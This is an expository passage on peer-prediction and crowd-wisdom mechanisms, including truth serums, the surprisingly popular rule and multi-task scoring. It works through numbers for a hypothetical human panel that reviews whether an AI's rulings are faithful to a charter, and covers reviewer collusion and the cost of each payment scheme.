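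According to *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2009), when there are two possible answers and each report is compared with only one other, every payment rule that makes honesty an equilibrium also has a dishonest equilibrium that pays more. Jurca and Faltings instead compare each report with several others and stop rewarding unanimity. Even a good plumber has an occasional unhappy customer, so unanimous praise is slightly suspicious. They pay a report most when all but one of the others agree with it, which requires at least four reporters.

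In a version for a panel of four, a reviewer who reports D earns $25 if exactly two of the other three also report D. One who reports F earns $10 if exactly two of the others also report F. A reviewer whose three colleagues all make the opposite report earns $1, and every other combination pays nothing. If her colleagues are honest, a reviewer who perceives D expects $4.97 from reporting D and $3.12 from reporting F. One who perceives F expects $3.78 from reporting F and $3.09 from reporting D. Honesty is still an equilibrium, but everyone reporting F is not, because they would all earn nothing and any of them could get $1 by switching to D.

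This works only if colluders all use the same strategy. Suppose three of the four agree always to write D, and the fourth always to write F. The three earn $25 each and the fourth earns $1, and none can gain by changing her report. Jurca and Faltings, in *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments* (2007), prove that some equilibrium of this kind exists whatever the payments, provided all the reporters can assign roles in advance. They suggest that such a coalition may not form if some members would earn less than they would by being honest. But a standing panel can take turns writing F, so that over four cases each reviewer would earn $76 without opening a file, compared with about $16 for honest work.

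Reviewers who talk after reading the files create a different problem. Once a reviewer knows exactly what the others will report, her own signal no longer changes what she expects to be paid for each report. The same report is best for her whether she perceived F or D, so no payment can make honesty strictly better in both cases. An organiser who uses these payments therefore has to collect the reports before the panel discusses a ruling.

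The results are better when some reviewers are sure to be honest. Jurca and Faltings show that payments can then make honesty the best choice for each colluder, whatever the other colluders do. This is impossible if more than half the group colludes. They computed the cheapest such payments for 5,000 randomly generated settings. The cost began to rise exponentially once the payments had to withstand collusion by more than a third of the group, so they suggest a third as the practical limit.

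### Why the answer alone is not enough

When a mechanism asks each person only for her answer to a single task, changing the payment rule can't remove the need to know the probabilities. Radanovic and Faltings (2013) prove in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals* that no payment rule for such a mechanism makes honesty an equilibrium for every set of beliefs the participants might share.

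Suppose the AI is faithful in 97% of routine disputes and 60% of hard ones, and reviewers are right 80% of the time in both.

| | Colleague's chance of reporting D if the reviewer perceives F | Colleague's chance of reporting D if the reviewer perceives D |
|---|---|---|
| Routine disputes | 0.205 | 0.266 |
| Hard disputes | 0.286 | 0.636 |

The cut-off must lie between 0.205 and 0.266 for routine disputes and between 0.286 and 0.636 for hard ones, so no single cut-off works for both. An organiser who can tell which disputes are hard can use a separate payment table for each kind, but one who can't will give some reviewers a reason to misreport.

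Radanovic and Faltings's proof uses a more extreme contrast. They take a set of beliefs like the panel's and swap two of the answers, so that the rare answer becomes the common one. They then show that no payment rule works for both versions. Adding more colleagues doesn't help, because any rule that worked for all beliefs could be reduced to one that compares two people. The theorem doesn't rule out mechanisms that rely on assumptions about people's beliefs. For instance, paying for a match works if everyone thinks her colleague's most likely answer is the same as her own. The organiser can also ask for more than an answer. In the Bayesian truth serum, for example, people also predict how others will respond.

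### Asking before and after

Witkowski and Parkes ask for predictions too, but they ask for the first one before the reviewer has seen anything. Their basic mechanism lets reviewers hold different prior beliefs and doesn't require the organiser to know any of them. On the panel it would work like this:

1. Before opening the file, the reviewer states the chance that a colleague will perceive D. With the panel's usual numbers, she says 0.26.
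2. She reads the file and states the chance again. After perceiving D she says 0.385, and after perceiving F she says 0.216.
3. The organiser records D if her number went up and F if it went down.
4. The organiser scores both numbers against the answer recorded in the same way for a colleague, and adds the two scores.

Witkowski and Parkes use a quadratic scoring rule, which awards 2*y* − *y*² points if the colleague's recorded answer is D and 1 − *y*² if it is F, where *y* is the stated chance of D. A reviewer who perceives D expects 0.763 points if she honestly gives 0.385 as her second number, and 0.735 if she pretends to have perceived F and gives 0.216. A colleague who thinks the AI is nearly always wrong would give a different first number, but whether her second number was higher or lower would still reveal her signal.

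The reviewer must give her first answer before she learns anything about the case. Otherwise the organiser can't tell whether a stated chance of 0.385 comes from someone who expected few departures and perceived one, or from someone who expected many and perceived none. The method also handles only two possible answers. In a second version, the reviewer gives a prediction before reading and then simply reports F or D. This is easier for her, but the organiser must know a minimum for how much her beliefs would differ between the two signals.

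Even the basic version assumes that perceiving D makes a reviewer expect more Ds from others. The reviewer who found the hidden definition might start with an estimate of 0.26, realise that the ruling will look fine to anyone who misses the clause, and lower her estimate to 0.2. The organiser would then record F for her, even though she alone had found the error.

The method also does not prevent coordination. If reviewers agree to state 0.01 before reading and 0 afterwards, the organiser records F for all of them and each earns almost 2 points per case, compared with an average of about 1.62 for honest reviewers.

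### Learning the probabilities as reports come in

An organiser with a steady flow of cases can try to learn the probabilities instead of asking for them. *Partial Truthfulness in Minimal Peer Prediction Mechanisms with Limited Knowledge* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2018) describes a mechanism that pays people for matching but divides the payment by an assumed frequency of the answer, so a match on a rare answer pays more. On the panel, honesty is an equilibrium if the assumed frequency of D is between 0.216 and 0.385. Above that range everyone has a reason to write F, and below it everyone has a reason to write D.

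The mechanism tries different assumed frequencies on successive groups and increasingly uses those that produce the most disagreement. Two honest panel reviewers disagree on 32% of cases, and disagreement falls sharply when a bad assumption pushes everyone towards one answer. Some reports are dishonest while the mechanism is learning, but the expected number of them grows only logarithmically with the number of participants.

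Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design*, try to keep reports honest during the learning as well. Their mechanism estimates how reviewers' signals are related, with a margin of error, and sets the lowest payments that would make honesty worthwhile for every possibility within that margin. As reports accumulate, the margin shrinks, and so do the payments. They prove that reports stay truthful with high probability and that the total extra cost of not knowing the probabilities grows roughly with the square root of the number of cases. Four times as many cases would therefore about double the total extra cost and halve it per case. They also prove that no adaptive mechanism can do fundamentally better in the worst case.

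Getting started is difficult because the first margin of error may be so wide that it includes both the routine and the hard disputes above, in which case no payment will work across the whole range. Revealing the true answers in a fixed number of rounds, as Han and colleagues' model allows, would be one way to narrow the margin.

They also assume that the underlying probabilities stay the same and that participants care only about their pay in the current round. An update to the AI could change how often its rulings are faithful, so the organiser might have to start learning again. Permanent reviewers would have a reason to consider their future pay, since the reports they file this month help set what they earn next month.

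## The Bayesian truth serum and the surprisingly popular answer

An organiser who doesn't know how often rulings are faithful, or how accurate the reviewers are, can ask the reviewers to predict one another's answers. In 2004, Dražen Prelec of MIT built a mechanism on this idea called the Bayesian truth serum. Each reviewer reads the file, reports F or D, and predicts what share of the panel will give each answer. She makes this prediction only once, after reading. The mechanism can handle more than two possible answers.

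### How the serum scores a reviewer

A reviewer who reports answer *k* receives

score = ln(*x̄*ₖ / *ȳ*ₖ) + Σⱼ *x̄*ⱼ ln(*y*ⱼ / *x̄*ⱼ).

Here *x̄*ⱼ is the share of the panel that reported answer *j*, *y*ⱼ is the share she predicted, and *ȳ*ⱼ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions (the *n*th root of the product of all *n* predictions). The first part is the information score, which is positive if her answer is more common than the panel predicted. The second part is the prediction score, which is zero if her predicted shares match the actual shares exactly and negative otherwise.

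The information score works because people who hold a view have more reason than others to think it is common. A panel reviewer who perceives D expects 38% of her colleagues to perceive D, while one who perceives F expects only 22%. The first reviewer knows this, so she expects the panel's average prediction for D to be about 28%, lower than the share she expects to report it. For F, she expects an average prediction of about 72% but only 62% of reports. D therefore has the higher expected score for her, even though she expects to be in the minority.

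In a large, honest panel, 80% of reviewers report D when the ruling departs and 20% do when it is faithful.

| | Ruling departs | Ruling is faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Share reporting D | 80% | 20% |
| Geometric mean of predictions for D | 34.3% | 24.3% |
| Geometric mean of predictions for F | 64.6% | 74.7% |
| Information score for reporting D | 0.848 | −0.193 |
| Information score for reporting F | −1.172 | 0.069 |

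A reviewer who perceives D thinks there is a 31% chance that the ruling departs, so she expects an information score of 0.13 if she reports D and −0.31 if she reports F. A reviewer who perceives F expects 0.04 if she reports F and −0.17 if she reports D.

Bayes' rule shows why this holds for other probabilities too. In a large honest panel, the information score for report *k* equals the average of ln P(truth | *k*, colleague's signal) over all colleagues, plus terms that her report can't change. The payment therefore gives her the same incentive she would have if an organiser who knew the truth used the logarithmic score on a forecast built from her report and a colleague's.

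The two parts of the score cancel out across the panel, so the average score is always zero and the organiser has to add a fixed fee. A reviewer who writes F without reading, and predicts 26% D, averages −0.128 when her colleagues are honest. To cover $100 of reading time, the organiser would have to pay about $780 a point. An honest reviewer's highest and lowest payments would then be about $1,900 apart, compared with about $6,800 under the logarithmic peer-prediction scores.

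### What the theorem assumes

Prelec proved that honest answers and honest predictions form an equilibrium in a large enough group. The reviewers must share a common prior, but the organiser doesn't need to know it. Suppose one reviewer thinks half of all rulings depart but knows her colleagues think only 10% do. After perceiving F, she still thinks there is a 20% chance the ruling departs, so she expects 0.02 from reporting D and −0.18 from reporting F, and she should report D whatever she perceives.

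With these numbers, a lone dissenter does best by being honest if she thinks between about 3% and 34% of rulings depart. The serum can therefore work despite some disagreement. Rival schools of legal interpretation are a harder case because their members may have no common prior at all.

The theorem also assumes that respondents are interchangeable, meaning that each has the same chance of perceiving D given the truth. The reviewer who alone found the drafters' definition of "hearing" doesn't fit this assumption, because she expects only 20% of her colleagues to report D, as they would for a faithful ruling. She would score −0.19 for reporting D and 0.07 for reporting F, so she has a reason to hide her discovery.

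The theorem also does not rule out collusion. Suppose every reviewer reports D at random on 26% of cases, without reading anything, and predicts 26%. In a large panel, both answers are exactly as common as predicted, so everyone scores zero. Nobody can gain by changing her report or prediction, so this is an uninformative equilibrium. Reviewers score as much on average as they would by reporting honestly, without doing the work.

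The serum can reward lying when the group is small. Witkowski and Parkes's *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (2014, first presented in 2012) gives an example with three people in which an honest person expects a score of −0.45 but could get 0.30 by misreporting her signal.

The same thing happens on a panel of three. The version for finite groups adds one imaginary report of each kind to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. It also leaves out the reviewer and one colleague at a time, so only one real report remains. If that report is F, the share of Ds is one third and the remaining colleague's prediction is 22%. If it is D, the share is two thirds and the prediction is 38%. D is therefore always surprisingly common, and a reviewer who perceives F expects an information score of 0.92 for writing D and −0.52 for writing F. With the panel's probabilities, honesty is the best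 choice only when there are at least 12 reviewers. This minimum depends on the common prior, so an organiser who doesn't know the prior can't tell whether the panel is big enough.

### Versions for small groups

Witkowski and Parkes designed a robust version that makes honesty an equilibrium for any group of three or more, provided there are only two possible answers. Suppose Ann, Beth and Carol review a ruling. To score Ann, the organiser does the following:

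1. Take Beth's prediction of the share of Ds, and call the smaller of that number and one minus that number the step.
2. Add the step to Beth's prediction if Ann reported D, or subtract it if she reported F.
3. Score the result as a forecast of Carol's report, using the quadratic rule from the before-and-after method.
4. Score Ann's own prediction against Carol's report in the same way, and add the two scores.

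Under the quadratic rule, Ann's expected loss is the squared distance between the forecast and her belief, so she wants the two to be as close as possible. Suppose Beth perceived D and predicted 0.385. If Ann knew this, she would put the chance of Carol reporting D at 0.584 after perceiving D herself and at 0.26 after perceiving F. Her belief is above Beth's prediction in the first case and below it in the second, so an honest report moves the forecast toward her belief. The same is true if Beth perceived F. Ann doesn't know what Beth perceived, but honesty still gives her the higher expected score from the adjusted forecast. After perceiving D, she expects 0.757 from reporting D and 0.615 from reporting F. After perceiving F, she expects 0.784 from reporting F and 0.734 from reporting D.

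The total score is always between 0 and 2, so nobody owes money. But if all three always write F and predict no Ds, each scores the full 2 points, compared with an average of 1.59 for honest work. For groups of four or more, Witkowski and Parkes suggest fixing the total budget and giving the remainder to one randomly excluded person. Honest people then earn at least as much as they would in any other equilibrium, but honest reporting still requires the effort of reading.

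Radanovic and Faltings's 2013 version works with more than two answers and as few as two people. If a reviewer's answer matches a colleague's, she scores 1 divided by the share that the colleague predicted for that answer. Otherwise, she scores 0 for her answer. She also gets a separate score for her own prediction. On the panel, a match on D scores 1 / 0.385 = 2.6 and a match on F scores 1 / 0.784 = 1.28. A reviewer who perceives D therefore expects a score of 0.385 × 2.6 = 1 from reporting D and 0.615 × 1.28 = 0.79 from reporting F.

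The method requires that people who perceive an answer expect it to be more common than people who perceive a different answer expect it to be. Reviewers can also easily exploit the method by colluding. For example, if two reviewers both report D and predict that only 1% of reports will be D, each earns 100 points for the match.

*PeerBTS* (Lyon, Lev and Mattei, 2026) applies the robust serum to groups that choose the best of their own members' work, such as a conference where the people who submit papers also review them. Many existing systems ensure that a reviewer can't improve her own paper's chances by marking down others. But if her reviews can't affect whether her paper is selected, and selection is all she cares about, she has no reason to read carefully. Lyon and colleagues prove that an anonymous system can't solve both problems if it collects only reviews.

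PeerBTS therefore also asks reviewers to predict how many others will approve each paper. It fills most of the places using an existing selection method and the rest by a lottery, in which a reviewer's chances depend on her score from the robust serum. The same person can win both ways, and the conference then accepts fewer papers than planned. Removing earlier winners from the lottery would avoid this, but a reviewer could then improve her own chances in the lottery by helping a strong rival win a regular place.

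The lottery can select a poor paper because its author predicts well. In simulations, the quality of the selected papers fell as more places went to the lottery, and accurate predictors received only about 20% more reward than poor ones even at favourable settings. Lyon and colleagues recommend reserving only a few places for it. In a pilot, 60 reviewers at a workshop predicted papers' final scores with an average error of 0.69 on a five-point scale. This suggests that reviewers can make useful predictions, but the pilot didn't test whether the lottery makes them more careful or more honest.

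Lyon and colleagues criticise older schemes for rewarding agreement with the average, but they concede that the robust serum's incentives "are fundamentally incentives to follow the pack". So the only reviewer who found the drafters' definition would still earn more by writing F.

### Choosing the answer that is more common than predicted

The organiser can also use the predictions to decide which answer is right, even if nobody's pay depends on them. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) propose choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which they call the surprisingly popular answer.

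Researchers asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and how they thought others would answer. Most said yes, because Philadelphia is a large and famous city. Those who knew that the capital is Harrisburg said no, but they expected to be outnumbered. Both groups therefore predicted many yes answers, and the actual share of yes answers was lower than the average prediction. The correct answer, "no", was surprisingly popular, meaning that more people chose it than predicted.

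Now suppose that 10% of the AI's rulings depart, that only 40% of reviewers notice when one does, and that 10% perceive a departure when a ruling is faithful. A reviewer who perceives D should think there is only a 31% chance that the ruling departs. She predicts that about 19% of the panel will report D (0.31 × 40% + 0.69 × 10%). A reviewer who perceives F predicts 12%.

| | Ruling departs | Ruling is faithful |
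|---|---|---|
| Actual share reporting D | 40% | 10% |
| Average predicted share | 15% | 13% |
| Majority answer | F | F |
| Surprisingly popular answer | D | F |

A large panel that follows the majority misses every departure, while the surprisingly popular answer is right each time.

The proof for two answers starts from the fact that an answer gets more votes when it is correct than when it is wrong. People don't know which answer is correct, so each person's prediction of an answer's vote share is a weighted average of its shares in the two cases. The average prediction for the correct answer must therefore be lower than its actual share, unless everyone is already certain it is correct.

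Asking people how confident they are isn't enough to identify the correct answer. Prelec and colleagues show this with two imaginary questions, modelled on whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it isn't) and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is).

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | No | Yes |
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
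| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share of yes votes | 81% | 42% |

The votes and the confidence levels are identical, so no method that uses only those can get both questions right. The predictions differ because the voters started with different beliefs about how people would vote if each answer were true.

When a question has three or more possible answers, several can be more popular than predicted. The organiser can then use the predictions to work out each answer's overall share across all cases of this kind, and divide the answer's actual share by that overall share. In the panel example, D makes up 13% of reports overall and F makes up 87%. When a ruling departs, D scores 40 / 13 = 3.1 and F scores 60 / 87 = 0.7. Prelec and colleagues prove that the correct answer has the highest ratio if the people who vote for each answer are the ones who think it most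 likely to be correct.

### Tests of the surprisingly popular rule

The 2017 paper tested the rule on 490 items whose answers were known. Three groups of students and volunteers answered the same 50 questions about state capitals, and online workers answered 80 trivia questions. Twenty-five dermatologists judged whether skin lesions in 80 pictures were cancerous, each seeing 60 of them. Art professionals and MIT students guessed the prices of 90 artworks.

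Overall, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 items for which people also stated their confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than the majority and 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence. The reduction in errors was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for trivia. On the trivia questions, most people predicted that answers would split close to evenly, and the rule had little chance to overturn the majority.

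The art results most resemble the panel's problem of finding rare departures. Expensive works are rare, so people were reluctant to guess that a picture they didn't recognise was worth more than $30,000. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly valuing it above $30,000, but the majority vote had only a 10% chance of doing so. The surprisingly popular rule corrected this by accepting "expensive" when about 25% of people chose it.

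The choice of questions probably helped the surprisingly popular rule. Each question about capitals named the state's largest city, which people easily mistake for the capital, and the researchers picked the trivia questions so that the majority would be wrong about half the time. The rule has less room to improve on the majority when the majority is usually right.

The rule has done less well in later tests on predictions of future events. Lee, Danileiko and Vi asked people to predict the 256 games of an American football season and first reported that the rule got 174 right, slightly more than the majority did. Their *Corrigendum for “Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games”* corrects a coding error and lowers the figure to 170, slightly fewer than the majority got right.

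In *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) ran three more tests, which they preregistered.

| Events | Who predicted | Majority correct | Surprisingly popular correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games | All students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| 216 football games | Top scorers on a knowledge test | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| 110 US election races | All online workers | 79.1% | 80.0% |
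| 110 US election races | Self-described experts | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| 110 US election races | Top scorers on a knowledge test | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| 465 basketball games | Mostly fans from online forums | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The rule did best among people who had shown they knew the subject, but it beat the majority by only 2.5 football games, 3.5 election races and 6.5 basketball games. Rutchick and colleagues call their findings inconclusive. The forecasting site FiveThirtyEight beat the rule in all three tests.

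Sports and elections may be a hard test for the rule because nobody knows the result in advance, whereas some people do know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania. Legal review could resemble either case, since one reviewer may have found a clause that settles the question, or the whole panel may be weighing the same uncertain arguments. Prelec and colleagues suggest using the rule for legal disputes, but none of the 490 items they tested was a legal dispute.

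The election results also show that an organiser can't rely on reviewers to say whether they are experts. *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd when past performance is unknown* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020) and the related *Hidden Experts in the Crowd* instead identify experts from people's predictions of others' forecasts.

### When the rule misses a knowledgeable minority

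The proof assumes an unlimited number of respondents. In a small group, an answer can be surprisingly popular only by chance. Lee and colleagues describe a game in which 22% of their participants backed the Cleveland Browns and the average prediction of that share was 20%, so the rule selected the Browns, who lost. The study's largest weekly group had 33 people, so the two-point gap was smaller than one person's vote.

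This would be a serious problem for the panel. In the example with a 40% detection rate, the rule chooses D whenever more than 13% of reviewers report it. If 100 reviewers examine a faithful ruling, an average of about 10 will raise a false alarm, but 14 or more will do so about 12% of the time. The panel would catch nearly every departure, but more than half of the rulings it flagged would be faithful. It would be right on 89% of all rulings, slightly less often than a panel that always followed the majority. With 15 reviewers, the rule would flag 45% of faithful rulings.

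The organiser could flag a ruling only when D's actual share is well above its predicted share. But choosing the right margin requires knowing how often rulings depart and how often reviewers make mistakes, and the rule was supposed to work without that knowledge.

A few dishonest reviewers can also change the result. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) notes that the rule is designed for people who don't act strategically. If three members of the 100-person panel want a faithful ruling struck down, they can report D and predict that almost nobody else will. In a typical case, this is enough to make D surprisingly popular. Prelec and colleagues suggest using the truth serum to discourage such false predictions. But a false prediction would lower each member's score by only about 0.2 points, and the three may care much more about the ruling.

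The rule can also fail with honest reviewers if they report their best guess about the ruling rather than what they perceived in the file. They will then all answer F, so there will be no minority answer for the rule to select. In their simulations of the method, Prelec and colleagues discarded cases in which people with different signals would all vote the same way.

Poor predictions are less of a problem. Some reviewers may find the prediction too hard and answer 50%. This raises the predicted share of Ds and makes the rule more likely to pick the majority answer, but in a large panel the rule would start to miss departures only if more than 70% of reviewers answered this way.

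The rule has more trouble when some errors are much harder to spot than others. Suppose 2% of reviewers find the drafters' definition of "hearing" and report D, while 10% of the rest report D by mistake. The reviewers who missed the definition make their usual predictions of D's share, which average about 13%. The actual share is just under 12%, so the rule chooses F. The proof assumes only two possible situations, one for each answer, so it doesn't cover a panel that finds some departures easily and almost always misses others.

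Finally, everyone may be missing the same evidence. If the minutes recording what the drafters meant were lost, there may be no knowledgeable minority left. Prelec and colleagues say that the rule finds the best answer given the available evidence, but that this answer may still be wrong. They suggest wording questions to make this clear. The organiser would then ask whether the ruling is more likely than not to be faithful, given the charter and the case file. But reviewers would then be giving their best guess, so on a panel where most rulings are faithful, everyone might answer F.

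## Scoring reviewers across many cases at once

On a single ruling, two reviewers who both read the file can produce the same pair of reports as two who always write F. An organiser can tell these pairs apart by comparing their reports across many similar rulings. When one reviewer's report on the first ruling matches her colleague's report on the second, the match has nothing to do with what is in either file. The organiser can use the rate of such matches to estimate how often the two would agree by accident.

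Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) used this in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* to design a payment rule for jobs such as grading coursework and spotting adult images, where a lazy worker can simply approve everything.

### Subtracting accidental agreement

In its simplest form, the rule would work like this on the panel:

1. Take a ruling that both reviewers judged, and pay each of them one point if their reports match.
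2. Take the first reviewer's report on a second ruling and the other reviewer's report on a third, and subtract one point if those match.

The reviewers don't know in advance which ruling will serve which purpose. Honest reviewers match on 68% of shared rulings. When their answers on different rulings are compared, they match with probability 0.74 × 0.74 + 0.26 × 0.26 = 0.615, so they average 0.68 − 0.615 = 0.065 points. Reviewers who always write F match every time in both comparisons and earn 1 − 1 = 0. Reviewers who write D at random on 26% of cases also average zero.

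The subtraction also removes the bias against rare answers. A reviewer's expected score for reporting D is the chance that her colleague reports D on the same ruling minus the chance that the colleague reports D on an unrelated one. If she perceives D, her expected score is 0.385 − 0.26 = 0.125 for reporting D and 0.615 − 0.74 = −0.125 for reporting F. If she perceives F, it is 0.044 for reporting F and −0.044 for reporting D.

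In effect, she should report D whenever she thinks her colleague is more likely than usual to report it. The cut-off is the colleague's overall rate of Ds, which the organiser doesn't need to know. This rate varies with the kind of dispute, so the cut-off is 0.218 for a stack of routine disputes and 0.44 for a stack of hard ones.

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work is an equilibrium if every reviewer who makes an effort is right more than half the time. They also prove that no other equilibrium pays more, as long as reviewers treat all their cases alike. The organiser would have to pay about $1,540 a point to cover $100 of reading time, which would put the highest and lowest payments for a case about $3,100 apart. Averaging the deduction over many pairs of rulings would roughly halve that gap.

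Blind reporting is still an equilibrium, though it pays nothing. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that it stops being one if there is any chance, however small, that a reviewer will be compared with a trusted colleague who does the work. But the payments must then be large enough to make reading worth the effort. If everyone else is blind and one comparison in twenty is with a trusted reviewer of the usual accuracy, a reviewer who reads gains only 0.003 points a case, and the organiser would have to pay about $31,000 a point.

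The rule also fails for the reviewer who was the only one to find the drafters' definition of "hearing", because she thinks her colleague is less likely than usual to report D.

### More than two answers

Suppose the form also lets reviewers answer "doubtful". Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, analyse such cases with a table they call the Delta matrix. Each entry is the probability that two reviewers perceive a given pair of answers on the same ruling, minus the probability that they would do so on different rulings. The panel's table might look like this:

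| | Second perceives F | Second perceives doubtful | Second perceives D |
|---|---|---|---|
| First perceives F | +0.10 | −0.04 | −0.06 |
| First perceives doubtful | −0.04 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| First perceives D | −0.06 | +0.02 | +0.04 |

Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, honest reviewers earn the sum of the diagonal, 0.16. But "doubtful" and D occur together more often than they would by chance, so reviewers can earn more by not distinguishing them. If both write D whenever they perceive either, they also collect the two entries of 0.02 and earn 0.20.

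This problem is common with graded answers. The simple rule is safe only if one reviewer's perceiving an answer makes a colleague less likely to perceive any other answer. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 of students' peer assessments on 104 questions in online courses. They found that this condition held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more.

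Their Correlated Agreement mechanism gives a point when two reviewers' answers on the same ruling form a pair with a positive entry in the table, and subtracts a point when their answers on two different rulings form such a pair. Honest reviewers now earn the sum of the positive entries, 0.20, on average. No strategy can earn more, because the score is highest when it counts every positive entry and no negative one. A reviewer who ignores the files earns zero on average, because every row and column of the table sums to zero.

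Shnayder and colleagues call this property informed truthfulness. No combination of strategies scores higher than honesty, and honesty scores strictly higher than any combination in which someone ignores her signal when reporting. Other strategies can still tie with honesty. In the example, reviewers who turn "doubtful" into D also earn 0.20, so they no longer gain by merging the answers but have no reason to keep them apart. About half of the course questions had answers that the mechanism gave people no reason to keep apart.

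The organiser needs to know which entries are positive, but not how large they are. If she doesn't know, she can split the rulings into two random halves and use each half to estimate the signs for scoring the other. Reviewers could distort the estimates, but no set of signs would give them a higher score than honest reviewers get with the true signs. With a limited number of cases, honesty is only approximately the best strategy. Shnayder and colleagues' proof requires a number of cases that grows with the cube of the number of possible answers, so it requires about 16 times as many cases for five grades as for two.

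### Paying for information

Yuqing Kong and Grant Schoenebeck found a more general principle behind these rules, which Kong (2019) summarises in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*. They propose paying each reviewer the mutual information between her reports and a colleague's, a measure of how much one tells you about the other. The standard version, due to Claude Shannon, is

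mutual information = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) ln [*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*))],

where *p*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that the first reviewer reports *a* and the second reports *b* on the same ruling, and the sum covers every pair of answers. It is zero when the reports are unrelated. For honest panel reviewers it is 0.0135.

Mutual information can't rise when a reviewer garbles her signal, meaning that she changes it by a fixed or random rule before reporting it. For example, she might soften half of her Ds to F. Garbling adds no information about the ruling and may destroy some, so a reviewer who is paid for mutual information can't gain by it, whatever her colleague does.

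Shannon's measure is hard to use as a payment because it contains logarithms. No payment calculated from a fixed number of cases equals the measure exactly on average, so the guarantee is exact only with infinitely many cases.

Kong solved this by using the determinant of the table of report pairs. With two possible answers, the determinant is the probability that both reviewers report F times the probability that both report D, minus the product of the probabilities of the two kinds of disagreement. For honest reviewers, that is 0.58 × 0.10 − 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.0324. If both always write F, the determinant is 1 × 0 − 0 × 0 = 0.

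| Strategies | Agreement minus accidental agreement | Mutual information | Size of determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.065 | 0.0135 | 0.0324 |
| One softens half of her Ds to F | 0.032 | 0.0056 | 0.0162 |
| Both always write F | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both swap F and D | 0.065 | 0.0135 | 0.0324 |
| Only one swaps F and D | −0.065 | 0.0135 | 0.0324 |

Garbling multiplies the determinant by a number between −1 and 1. For the reviewer who softens half of her Ds, that number is 0.5. Only honest reporting and relabelling the answers leave the determinant's absolute value unchanged.

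### The determinant mechanism

Kong's mechanism needs at least four rulings when there are two possible answers. The organiser divides the rulings into two batches, counts how often each pair of reports occurs in each batch, and multiplies the determinants of the two tables of counts. With two rulings in a batch, the determinant is 1 if each reviewer wrote one F and one D and they did so in the same order, −1 if they did so in opposite orders, and 0 otherwise. The average payment is proportional to the square of the determinant in the table above.

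Kong proves that this mechanism is dominantly truthful, meaning that honesty maximises a reviewer's expected pay whatever strategies her colleagues use. If at least one colleague with related signals is honest, honesty also pays strictly more than any other strategy except relabelling. This is close to the guarantee a weather forecaster has when she is scored against the actual weather, and the organiser doesn't need to know any probabilities. But the theorem assumes that reviewers already have their signals. If every colleague is blind, a reviewer earns zero on average whether or not she reads.

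The guarantee is also expensive when there are few cases. Honest panel reviewers earn an average of 0.0042 points for four rulings. To cover $400 of reading time, the organiser would have to pay about $95,000 a point. A reviewer would get nothing about 97% of the time and would otherwise win or lose $95,000.

Adding cases reduces the error only slowly. With 50 rulings in each batch, the determinant estimated from one batch would still typically miss the true value of 0.0324 by about 0.03. Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, derive the least variable payment for any fixed number of cases when there are two possible answers. They also show that no measure of this kind works with three or fewer cases, that only the squared determinant works with four or five, and that others become available at six.

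Kong (2026) proves in *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* that 2*n* cases are necessary and sufficient with *n* possible answers, so five grades need at least ten cases. If one reviewer grades from one to five and her colleague only writes F or D, no such mechanism can pay the first reviewer anything on average. With three or more answers, the determinant can also be zero or close to it when the reports are clearly related. In the example with "doubtful", if reviewers perceive F 60% of the time and the other two answers 20% each, the determinant is only 0.0004.

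### Correcting for a colleague's mistakes

If an organiser knows that a colleague is wrong 20% of the time, they can score a reviewer against her reports and correct for her errors. In *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, Liu, Wang and Chen (2020) ask each person for a probability, score it against another person's report as if that report were the truth, and adjust the payment for the errors in that report.

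Take a reviewer who perceives D and states a 0.69 chance that the ruling is faithful. With an answer key and the quadratic scoring rule, she would earn about 0.905 if the ruling is faithful and 0.521 if it departs. The organiser instead looks for two payments, *x* if her colleague reports F and *y* if the colleague reports D, that average out to the same amounts:

0.8*x* + 0.2*y* = 0.905 if the ruling is faithful

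0.2*x* + 0.8*y* = 0.521 if it departs

The solution is about 1.03 for *x* and 0.39 for *y*. The organiser can do the same for any forecast, so a reviewer's expected pay is the same as if she were scored against an answer key, and she does best by stating her true belief.

Less accurate colleagues make the payments more variable. Here the difference between *x* and *y* is about 0.64, but it would be about 3.8 if colleagues were right only 55% of the time. If they always write F, the equations have no solution.

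The organiser has to estimate the error rates from the reports. An earlier version, *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018), assigns each task to three people. Each person may need to do only a couple of tasks if the crowd is large, because the estimates draw on everyone's reports.

However, two explanations always fit the pattern equally well. For example, 90% of rulings might be faithful and reviewers right 80% of the time, or 10% might be faithful and reviewers wrong 80% of the time. To tell which is true, the organiser also needs to know whether more than half of the rulings are faithful.

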